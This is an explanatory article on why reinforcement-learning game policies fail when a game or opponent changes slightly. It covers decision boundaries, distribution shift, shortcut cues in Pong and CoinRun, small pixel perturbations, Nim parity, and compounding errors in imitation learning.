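# Why learned policies fail when a game or its opponents change slightly

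## What is a learned decision surface, and what counts as a change to the game?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a well-known early success, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. The networks beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. However, the skill such programs gain in one version of a game often carries over poorly to a slightly different version. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which trained programs play badly on slightly adjusted levels, and often fail when only the random seed that sets up the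 game changes.

The learner, or agent, interacts with an environment, here the game. The game's state at each step consists of the positions, speeds, remaining lives and whatever else determines what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and takes an action. The game then returns a reward and moves to a new state. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to raise the return, the sum of future rewards. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, for every step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route has the higher discounted return.

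Even in simple games, an observation can leave out part of the game's state. A single frame of a ball in flight, for example, does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave their network the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, for a total of 28,224 input values per decision.

### From action values to a boundary

Many agents do not store a policy directly. They estimate an action value, $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing on from there. For the best possible play, written with a star, the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

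$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. The rules of the game enter this equation twice, through the reward and through the odds of each next state, so a change to either generally changes the values. Mnih and colleagues built a network with one output for each legal action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), and apart from some random exploration the agent took the action with the largest output.

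Choosing the action with the largest value in each state divides the possible states into regions, one for each action. Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, describes the border between two regions using the gap $Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)$. The gap is positive where $a$ has the higher value, negative where $b$ does, and zero at the border. The whole division is the decision surface, and each border is a decision boundary.

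The decision boundary is easy to draw for a simplified paddle-and-ball game. The screen has columns numbered 0 to 20. A ball drops from column *b* at the top, and the paddle starts in column *p* at the bottom. The policy chooses left or right once per ball, and the paddle slides that way until it is where the ball will land or reaches the wall. A catch earns one point and ends the episode. Every state is then a point on a square, with *b* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical axis. If balls fall straight down, "right" is worth 1 and "left" is worth 0 when *p* is smaller than *b*, and the reverse is true when *p* is larger. The decision boundary is therefore the diagonal *p* = *b*, with "right" below it and "left" above. On the diagonal, the paddle is already in place, so both actions have the same value.

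A trained network only approximates that line. Its version may be slightly tilted, or bent in a corner of the sheet where few balls fell during training, and nobody watching the score would notice the error as long as balls rarely fall there.

The border gains dimensions as the state gains variables. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes it as switching points when the state is one number, switching curves when it is two, and higher-dimensional surfaces beyond that. For the Atari network, the surface lies in a space of 28,224 dimensions.

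The regions carry much less information than the values behind them. Only the sign of each gap affects the choice, so many different value functions produce the same policy. In the paper on tessellations, Pokou tested how much this simplifies the problem, using stock-keeping and queueing problems small enough to solve exactly. The best policies there had a few large regions with simple borders. On the stock-keeping problems, the best classifier trained to reproduce those regions was wrong on about 0.8% of states, while two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the values first, were wrong on about 61% and 62%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from correct answers supplied by an exact solver, which nobody has for a new game. The finding that the regions are large and simple is more useful here, but it concerns optimal policies in problems with two state variables. A neural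 network can also produce curved or disconnected regions, and the result does not guarantee that one trained on pixels will produce simple ones.

### One game as a member of a family

The standard model of such a game is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. When the agent can't see the state directly, the model also needs an observation function that turns states into pictures or other signals.

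A Markov decision process describes one game with one set of rules. It cannot represent a moved wall as a change to the same game, because moving the wall creates a different process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds a hidden parameter, called the context, that sets both the dynamics and the rewards and stays constant while the agent acts. Its example is a website whose customers behave differently depending on their age, location and device.

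Kirk and colleagues use a broader version. Each episode starts by drawing a context $c$ from a distribution, and $c$ stays fixed until the episode ends. It can set the starting states, transitions, rewards and observations, but not the list of actions. The entries of $c$ are environment variables such as wall positions, object speeds, colours and the opponent's strategy. A variant is a game whose $c$ differs from those used in training, and a zero-shot test measures the policy on variants without further training.

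In Procgen, a collection of arcade games with computer-generated levels, the context is the seed from which the program builds a level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 seeds for 25 million steps, then test it on the full range of seeds. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a small maze called Four Rooms as an example. The context there is easier to interpret. It consists of the agent's starting square, the goal square and the doorways between the rooms.

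Whether the agent can observe the context makes a large difference. If it can, adding $c$ to the state recovers an ordinary Markov decision process, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) points out. In Four Rooms, the picture shows the doorways and the goal, so the policy has all the information it needs to act well in any layout. But training may not teach the network to use that information. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes the usual outcome as overfitting to the context parameters.

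### The kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues sort variation by which part of the model the context changes: the starting state (which includes the layout), the dynamics, the observation or the reward. Opponents need a fifth category because the survey leaves out games with several learners, though it notes that one can treat the other players mathematically as part of the dynamics.

| Kind of change | What the context alters | Example |
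|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The observation function | The background of a grid game turns white; the walls and goal stay where they were |
| Layout | The starting state, and through it the states that can occur | The doorways in Four Rooms move |
| Dynamics | The transition function | The ball in a paddle game flies faster |
| Reward | The reward function | The goal in Four Rooms moves to another square |
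| Opponent | The transitions, through the other player's choices | The other player in a tennis game starts to aim for the corners |

Researchers have studied some of these kinds of change more than others. Among the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state or layout, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Many vary several things at once, but only one varies the dynamics alone and none varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since rearranging or repainting objects takes less work than writing a simulator with adjustable physics. So at least up to 2021, the available tests could show more about changes in layout and appearance than about changes in the rules.

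### Which states occur, and which action is right

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy encounters in training and those it encounters in use. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes it at the level of contexts, with one distribution over contexts for training and another for evaluation. For a single decision, it is more useful to describe the shift at the level of states, because two different things can shift there.

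An identity that Pokou derives keeps them apart. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy from the game's usual starts, and let $d^{\pi}$ record how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\!\left[\,\max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\,\right].$$

The bracket is the value lost through the policy's choice in one state, and it is zero wherever the choice is right. The loss over a whole game is the average of these amounts over the states the policy visits. A variant can therefore increase the loss by sending the policy to other states, which changes $d^{\pi}$, or by changing the correct values, which changes the bracket.

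Suppose balls in the paddle game fell only from columns 0 to 10 during training, but fall from columns 11 to 20 in the variant. The correct boundary is still the diagonal. Everything the policy learned about the left half of the sheet remains true, and it will still play perfectly if the network happened to extend the line correctly into the right half. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift.

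Now the balls fall from the old columns, but an invisible wind carries each one two columns to the left. The correct boundary moves to *p* = *b* − 2. A ball dropped from column 8 lands in column 6; with the paddle in column 7, the old policy goes right and misses. Between the old boundary and the new one, the policy is wrong no matter how thoroughly it learned the old game, and only new information can correct it. This is usually called concept shift. How many balls the policy misses depends again on how often the game visits the states between the two boundaries. If the paddle starts in a random column, the policy misses one or two balls in 21, depending on how it breaks ties. If the machine always drops the ball one column to the right of the paddle, a policy that used to catch every ball now misses them all.

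This distinction needs two qualifications. First, a change in the values need not change the right action, which depends only on the signs of the gaps between them. Awarding two points per catch instead of one doubles every value but leaves the boundary where it was. Second, the distinction depends on what the agent can observe. If the screen shows a windsock, "ball at 8, paddle at 7, wind from the right" is a new state with its own right action, and the right actions for windless states stay the same. Weltevrede and colleagues make this argument in general form. Whenever the observation contains everything that affects transitions and rewards, one can rewrite the whole family of games as a single Markov decision process in which the context only selects the starting state. A visible rule change then counts as a change in which states occur. The old knowledge remains valid, but a policy that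 has never encountered a windsock has had no chance to learn what it means.

In reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary classification, the policy helps produce its own training data. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Its training samples then come mostly from the left-hand side, and when the best action switches to right, they come mostly from the right. The coverage of training, meaning which states the agent has visited, therefore depends on the policy as well as on the game.

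### What a score in the training game measures

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a game's states into three groups by which policies can reach them. On-policy states are those the trained policy reaches, with more than negligible probability, when it plays from the usual start. Off-policy but reachable states are those it does not reach but some other policy would. Unreachable states are legitimate positions that no policy can reach from the training starts. The game's rules must still define what happens next from these positions, so random pixels do not count.

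Their example is a small grid in which every move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The agent starts from a fixed square and earns a point at the goal. The squares on its learned path are on-policy, and other squares it could have passed through are off-policy but reachable. The upper left corner is unreachable because the agent cannot climb fast enough while moving right, but an agent placed there could still get to the goal.

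An agent performs well in any of the three classes when its value estimate is close to the return it actually gets and that return is close to the best possible. Witty and colleagues call success on the three classes repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. They don't reserve the word generalisation for any one of these, but their argument about lookup tables shows that they take extrapolation most seriously. An agent that stores a separate number for every state and action, and explores long enough to visit every reachable state, will pass the tests of repetition and interpolation. Most observers would still deny that it generalises, because it cannot infer anything about a state it has not visited, and only tests on unreachable states reveal this.

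A policy's score in its training game is its average return over episodes played from the usual start, so the score doesn't reflect how the policy would play in states it never visits. If the game is deterministic and has a fixed start, a policy that always takes the highest-valued action will replay the same sequence of moves every time, and a thousand episodes will provide no more evidence than one.

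Testers can reach the off-policy states without changing the game, by forcing some random moves or by starting the agent from the middle of a game played by a human or another agent. These states are weaker evidence because the agent may have visited them while exploring, and an outsider cannot tell without the training records. Unreachable states avoid this problem but require editing the game, which is why Witty and colleagues built an adjustable copy of the arcade game Amidar.

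Changes to a game differ in how long they keep the agent in unfamiliar states. Witty and colleagues note that after they change the starting position, an agent can later return to states it met in training and use what it learned there. Weltevrede and colleagues apply the idea of reachability to whole contexts, where no such return is possible. If the picture shows a doorway where no training maze had one, every state in the new maze is unreachable in training, even when the same generator produced all the mazes.

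## Why can a small change produce a wrong decision?

A policy can score poorly in a variant for several reasons, which the score alone cannot distinguish. The policy may never have visited states like the new ones, or it may have relied on a cue that the variant removes. It may have ranked the right action so slightly above another that a faint change in the picture reversed their order. In some games, the right action switches back and forth between neighbouring positions, which makes even the original game hard for a network to learn. These causes can combine, but each produces different results in experiments.

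| Cause | What goes wrong | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Training never corrected the policy's choices in the new states | Policies with similar training scores choose differently in the variant |
| Shortcut | The policy follows a cue that merely accompanied the right action | The mistakes follow the cue, and training without the cue removes them |
| Thin margin | Tiny changes to many pixels add up and carry the observation across the decision boundary | A carefully chosen pattern of changes switches the action, while random changes of the same size do not |
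| Sensitive game | The right action changes abruptly from one position to the next | Mistakes persist in the original game, even in positions that training visited often |

### States that training never visited

A learning algorithm adjusts the network using the states the agent visits. A wrong choice in a state the agent never visits doesn't reduce its reward, so nothing in training corrects it. Suppose balls in the paddle game fall only from columns 0 to 10 during training. One network learns to go right whenever *p* is smaller than *b*, and another learns to go right whenever *p* is smaller than the lower of *b* and 10. These rules give the same move for every ball in training, so more play in that game would not reveal the difference. But if a ball falls from column 15 and the paddle starts in column 12, the first network goes right and catches it, while the second goes left and misses.

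Researchers call a problem underspecified when many different solutions explain the training data equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners may then have to supply extra information to pick out the solution they want. Otherwise, the inductive bias of the network and its training method determines the solution. Inductive bias is a built-in tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others.

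Results on the Atari game Boxing fit this account. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of Atari games altered by overwriting values in their memory. In one variant, the two boxers switch positions. Six agents that play from the screen image scored between 77 and 99 in the original game and between −16 and 94 in the variant. One agent's score did not drop, while another went from winning comfortably to losing. The six agents were trained with different learning algorithms, so the comparison only illustrates the argument. A direct test would train one algorithm many times from different random starting weights and check whether the resulting agents perform differently in the variant.

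A policy can be wrong in a new state because its training didn't cover that state, but this doesn't tell us which mistake it will make. Sometimes the mistake is quite predictable, because the network could rely on an easy cue during training.

### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two players send a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The agent's opponent is a paddle run by the computer, which keeps moving towards the height of the ball. Measure the three heights so that larger numbers are higher on the screen, and consider a policy that moves up when

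$$w\,(\text{ball} - \text{paddle}) + (1-w)\,(\text{enemy} - \text{paddle})$$

is positive and down when it is negative. Here "paddle" is the agent's own paddle, "enemy" is the computer's, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. As long as the enemy is level with the ball, the expression equals ball − paddle for any value of *w*. A policy that watches only the ball (*w* = 1) and one that watches only the enemy (*w* = 0) make the same moves and earn the same score.

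Suppose training settles on *w* = 0.5. With the paddle at 50 and both the ball and the enemy at 60, the sum is 10 and the agent correctly moves up. If the enemy freezes at 30, the sum becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and the agent moves down, away from the ball. For these positions the sum is 30*w* − 20, so the agent moves up only if *w* is above two-thirds. Training against an enemy that always stays level with the ball does not favor those values of *w*.

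*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose reasoning a person can read. These agents take a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. On Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. They suggest that the paddle is also the steadier signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

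To check whether ordinary agents had learned the same thing, the researchers made the enemy invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play, both for the readable agents and for networks that play from pixels. This was surprising because importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. But these maps show only which parts of the screen affect the output, and the formula above also depends on all three objects.

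An agent that fails at Pong when the enemy is hidden may have been using the enemy as a shortcut, or it may fail only because it never trained on a screen with one paddle. Removing the enemy from the agent's input during training gives better evidence of a shortcut. Readable agents trained without that input scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, against 17.2 for those trained with it, and they could also play when the enemy was invisible. The agents therefore didn't need information about the enemy to play well. In another experiment, agents that earned an extra reward for keeping their paddle near the ball's height also learned to play without relying on the enemy.

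HackAtari includes a version of Pong closer to the worked example. The enemy's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent, so every object looks normal and only their relative positions are new. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Blüml and colleagues report that DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. DQN is the value-learning method that Mnih and colleagues introduced, and PPO is a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. A third agent, IMPALA, played worse than the other two in the ordinary game but fell only from 9 to 6, a difference small enough to be chance. In terms of the formula, IMPALA acts as though its *w* were higher, but nobody has examined the network to check.

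### Running past the coin

A policy that follows a shortcut can fail while still looking skilful. In CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen collection, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

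In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. An experiment in a small grid world measured the distinction by comparing how well two explanations predict an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some goal square, or that it is following a fixed rule without any goal. The goal explanation received a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked competently to the goal's old position, but only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck when its starting square changed.

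The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with coins only at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. The small difference may be due to learning to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with the estimated rate at which an agent that cannot see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

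Several cues could explain why the agents ran right. In training, the coin always lay next to a tall wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the end wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which supports "move right" over "move to the wall". Yet the same training had taught the agents' critic a different cue. The critic is a network output that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, and it gave its highest values just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

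Changes to the training levels give further evidence that the cue is responsible. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at reaching it in new places. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and those agents handled coins placed anywhere. Occasional levels in which running right earned nothing were apparently enough to teach agents to go for the coin.

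Breaking a pattern slightly during training does not always stop agents from relying on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it placed at random within a larger region around that corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because going there still brought them close to the cheese and the detour was short.

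In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. The training reward favoured neither cue, so the preference must have come from the inductive bias of the network and its training.

A shortcut can also be a habit that was useful in training. In a game of keys and chests, agents needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good habit. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now worthless. Agents also succeeded more often at collecting keys than at opening chests, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that this makes such a habit easier to learn.

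These results only partly separate shortcuts from missing coverage, because a shortcut can survive training only when training includes too few states, or none, in which following the cue leads to the wrong action. But if an agent has learned a shortcut, we can also predict what kind of mistake it will make, and in these experiments the agents made the same kind of mistake across several training runs.

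### Small changes to many pixels

A network can also choose wrongly in a familiar position when its preference for the right action is slight. Let $g(x) = Q(x,a) - Q(x,b)$ be the gap between the network's own value estimates for its chosen action $a$ and an alternative $b$, when the screen image is the list of pixel values $x$. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta,$$

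where the gradient $\nabla g$ lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel. The shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has a length of about

$$\frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x)\rVert}.$$

A small gap or a large gradient brings the boundary closer. With thousands of pixels, the gradient can be large even though no single pixel matters much.

Suppose someone may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to reduce the gap as far as possible. The best method is to lower every pixel that supports action $a$ and raise every pixel that counts against it, each by the full $\varepsilon$. The total reduction is then

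$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

An 84 by 84 pixel frame has 7,056 inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel changes by 0.01, and the gradient's average absolute size is 0.01, the gap moves by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.71. Changing all four frames that an Atari network usually receives would move it by about 2.8 at the same average gradient.

The two routes in the textbook example, one of 15 steps and one of 17, were worth 0.86 and 0.84. A gap of 0.02 between two actions would vanish if every pixel in one frame changed by about 0.0003 in the worst direction, which is less than a tenth of one step on an ordinary scale of 256 greys. Choosing the wrong route here loses only the true gap in value, which is small. But a shift of 0.71 could also reverse much larger gaps, where a wrong choice loses far more.

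The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Suppose every entry of the gradient has a size of exactly 0.01, and each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random with equal probability. Most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × √7,056, which is 0.0084. The worst-case change moves the gap 84 times as far, although it also changes every pixel by 0.01. This example is simplified, since real networks have uneven gradients, but it shows why an attacker who knows the gradient can cause wrong decisions that camera noise almost never causes.

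Huang and colleagues (2017) studied attacks of this kind on game-playing policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The altered image is usually not a screen that the game could produce, and it may look identical to the original to a person. Moving a wall changes fewer pixels, but each by a large amount. The result is a legitimate game position, and nobody picked the pixels to mislead the network. If a white block of 4 by 4 pixels moves to an empty part of a black screen, 32 pixels change by the full range of brightness. With the same gradient of 0.01, the gap would shift by at most 0.32, and by only about 0.06 if the effects of different pixels had random signs. But the straight-line approximation may not hold for changes this large.

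A vulnerability to pixel attacks therefore does not explain why a policy fails in a new layout. In Space Invaders, one change resembles both a pixel attack and a new layout. Blüml and colleagues moved the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, a shift that people often do not notice. DQN's score dropped from 4,173 to 1,314 after the one-pixel shift and to 475 after the three-pixel shift. PPO's score barely changed after the first shift (1,406 before, 1,533 after) and fell to 1,158 after the second. DQN may have had thin margins around the edges of the shields, but it may also have learned firing positions that the moved shields now blocked. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to compare these results with other one-pixel changes of the same size, especially changes that do not affect the paths of the shots.

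### When the right answer itself is sensitive

In the paddle game, the right action stays the same over large regions, so a network that treats similar positions alike will usually be correct. In other games, such as Nim, treating similar positions alike can lead to mistakes. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter overall wins. The player to move can force a win from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, but loses against correct play if the heap of 5 is replaced by a heap of 7.

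The rule behind this depends on the number of ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even.

| Heaps | In binary | Number of ones in each column | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 011, 100, 101 | 2, 1, 2 | Won, by taking two from the heap of three |
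| 3, 4, 7 | 011, 100, 111 | 2, 2, 2 | Lost |

In Nim, any change to a single heap turns a lost position into a won one, so the value of a position does not vary smoothly with the size of the heaps. One hidden heap can also make it impossible to tell who is winning, whereas in chess or Go, most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Finding the winner in Nim requires writing the heap sizes in binary and checking whether the number of ones in each column is even or odd. This check is the parity problem, which neural networks have well-documented trouble learning from examples.

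Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested how much this matters for methods modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Such a program learns by playing against itself (self-play). A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations uses both. The value network learns to predict each game's final result from every position in that game. Zhou and Riis built a version for Nim and compared its networks' outputs with the known correct answers.

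| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Value network: correct winner | Policy network: best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | About 90% | Clearly better than random |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | Over 60% | Better than random, by a smaller margin |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing | Close to random |

Accuracy fell with board size even though the rules and the starting heaps were the same in training and testing, so this is not distribution shift in the usual sense. Gaps in training coverage must play some part, because self-play does not visit all positions equally and the test positions on the larger boards were a random sample. But they cannot explain the result for the seven-heap starting position, which began every training game. There, the policy network spread its preferences almost evenly over the legal moves, and the value network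 rated the resulting positions as roughly even. A search of more than four million simulated continuations still did not settle on a winning move.

One of the mistakes on five heaps, by contrast, looks very much like missing coverage. The network gave 97.9% of its preference to the correct opening move, which removes the whole heap of nine. If a player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. There the network gave 97.4% of its preference to a losing move, and more than four million simulations did not correct this. The position is only one move from the start, but an agent that nearly always opens correctly will seldom meet it in games against itself.

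Zhou and Riis define a champion as a player who wins from the standard start, and an expert as one who finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. Their example is a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The winning opening is to take both counters from the larger heap, after which every remaining move is forced. An agent can memorise that opening and win every game. If the board has 99 single counters, the winning opening is to take only one counter from the heap of two. The memorised move now loses, and an agent trained on the first board has had little reason to learn the rule for choosing the correct one. In a sensitive game, a small change can therefore alter the right answer as well as expose a gap in what the agent learned.

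Two control experiments support the idea that parity is the main difficulty, though neither settles the matter. Zhou and Riis first replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position, and trained them on the five-heap board. The table for moves reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. But the table for values did about as well as the value network, so the network's disadvantage appeared only in choosing moves. The second control changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the policy network learned it within ten rounds of training, which shows that the program worked properly. However, "always take one" is a far easier strategy in every respect, so the rule change removed other difficulties along with parity.

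Both controls used five heaps, but the collapse occurred with seven. Zhou and Riis also did not search exhaustively through network designs and training settings. Their network, for example, read the heaps in a fixed order, although the order makes no difference to the game. They do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero-style methods can never master Nim. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis said that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

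Chess programs show the same weakness to a lesser degree, but search usually compensates for it. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, a chess position built to work like a small game of Nim. Its policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. The value network rated the winning move as good, and the search corrected the choice after examining only a few positions. In seven-heap Nim, by contrast, neither the policy network nor the value network gave the search useful guidance.

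Part of the trouble may lie in the training signal. While both players are still weak, the winner of a self-play game is often not the player who should have won, so many positions receive the wrong label. Wrong labels are especially harmful when a network has to learn parity, because it cannot fall back on partial patterns. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, reports evidence for this from Chomp. In that game, players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular bar, and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. Like Nim, Chomp is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Standard AlphaZero training produced strong but imperfect play. When correct moves from an exact solver were added to the training targets, the program matched the solver throughout full games on a 10 by 11 board, and mostly but not always on a 9 by 10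 board. So at least in Chomp, a network can learn much more of the right play than self-play alone teaches it. The same addition improved play in Connect Four, which is not an impartial game, but did not make it perfect.

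## How does one wrong decision grow into a lost game?

In the paddle game, the policy makes one choice per ball, so a wrong choice loses that ball but doesn't affect the next one. Most games require hundreds of choices in a row, and each choice affects what the policy observes next. A wrong move can therefore lead to a position where the policy is more likely to choose wrongly again.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play the platform game Super Mario Bros. by pressing the same buttons as an expert player, a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program sometimes failed to jump in time and left Mario pressed against the obstacle. The expert's games had no examples of how to jump from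 there, so Mario often stayed stuck.

### How errors add up

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner studies recordings of the expert's games and never plays during training. A mistake in this setting is any action that differs from the expert's. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from such mistakes can grow with the square of the game's length.

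Suppose a game lasts $T$ steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner would make a mistake at step $t$ in the states the expert reaches at that step, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the game.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner acts exactly as the expert would and visits the same states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$.
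2. In the worst case, every step from the mistake onwards costs 1. There are $T - t + 1$ such steps, which is never more than $T$.
3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2 .$$

With $e$ = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, the extra loss can reach 10 points. If each mistake lost one point and didn't affect the rest of the game, the total would be only $eT$ = 0.1.

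The extra loss is largest when all the mistakes come at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a wrong first move and no mistakes after that. If the wrong first move ruins all 100 steps, the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. When the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the middle of the formula is about 5. Ross and colleagues cite an example close to this, in which a program that predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction, with the same error rate of 0.001, can make about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

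The derivation does not depend on how the policy was trained, so it also applies to variants. In that case, the expert is a good player of the variant, and $e$ is the policy's error rate in the states that this player would visit. Once $e$ exceeds 1 in 100, the bound for a 100-step game is above the maximum possible loss of 100, so it no longer rules anything out.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

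The bound limits how much damage a given error rate can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how many recorded games a learner needs. In games where a player can score up to one point per step, the older analysis required a number that grows with the square of the game's length. Foster and colleagues proved that a number proportional to the length is enough under three conditions. The learner must use the same rule at every time step, the expert must always act the same way in the same state, and training must use the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability.

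Take the simplest case, in which every candidate rule is deterministic, and suppose one of them departs from the expert at some point in 5% of games. The chance that it matches the expert throughout 100 recorded games is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the recordings will almost certainly include a game in which it departs, however long the games are. A rule that matches the expert in every recording therefore probably departs in few games overall, and in each of those it can lose at most that game's total reward.

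Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider. For a given number of expert recordings, the share of reward lost did not increase as the games got longer, and on BeamRider it fell slightly.

This result assumes that the recordings come from the game the learner will play, so it gives no guarantee for a variant. It also assumes that the learner can copy the expert. A robot that sees less than its human teacher, or has a different body, may be unable to. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a learner must make some mistakes and therefore needs to interact with the environment during training.

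### Training on the learner's own mistakes

A mistake does little damage if the player can recover from it. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues imagine replacing the expert's decisions with the learner's, one step at a time. Each replacement adds cost only when the two would choose differently, and then at most $u$, so the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uTe$. With $u$ = 2 and the earlier numbers, this bound is 0.2 instead of 10.

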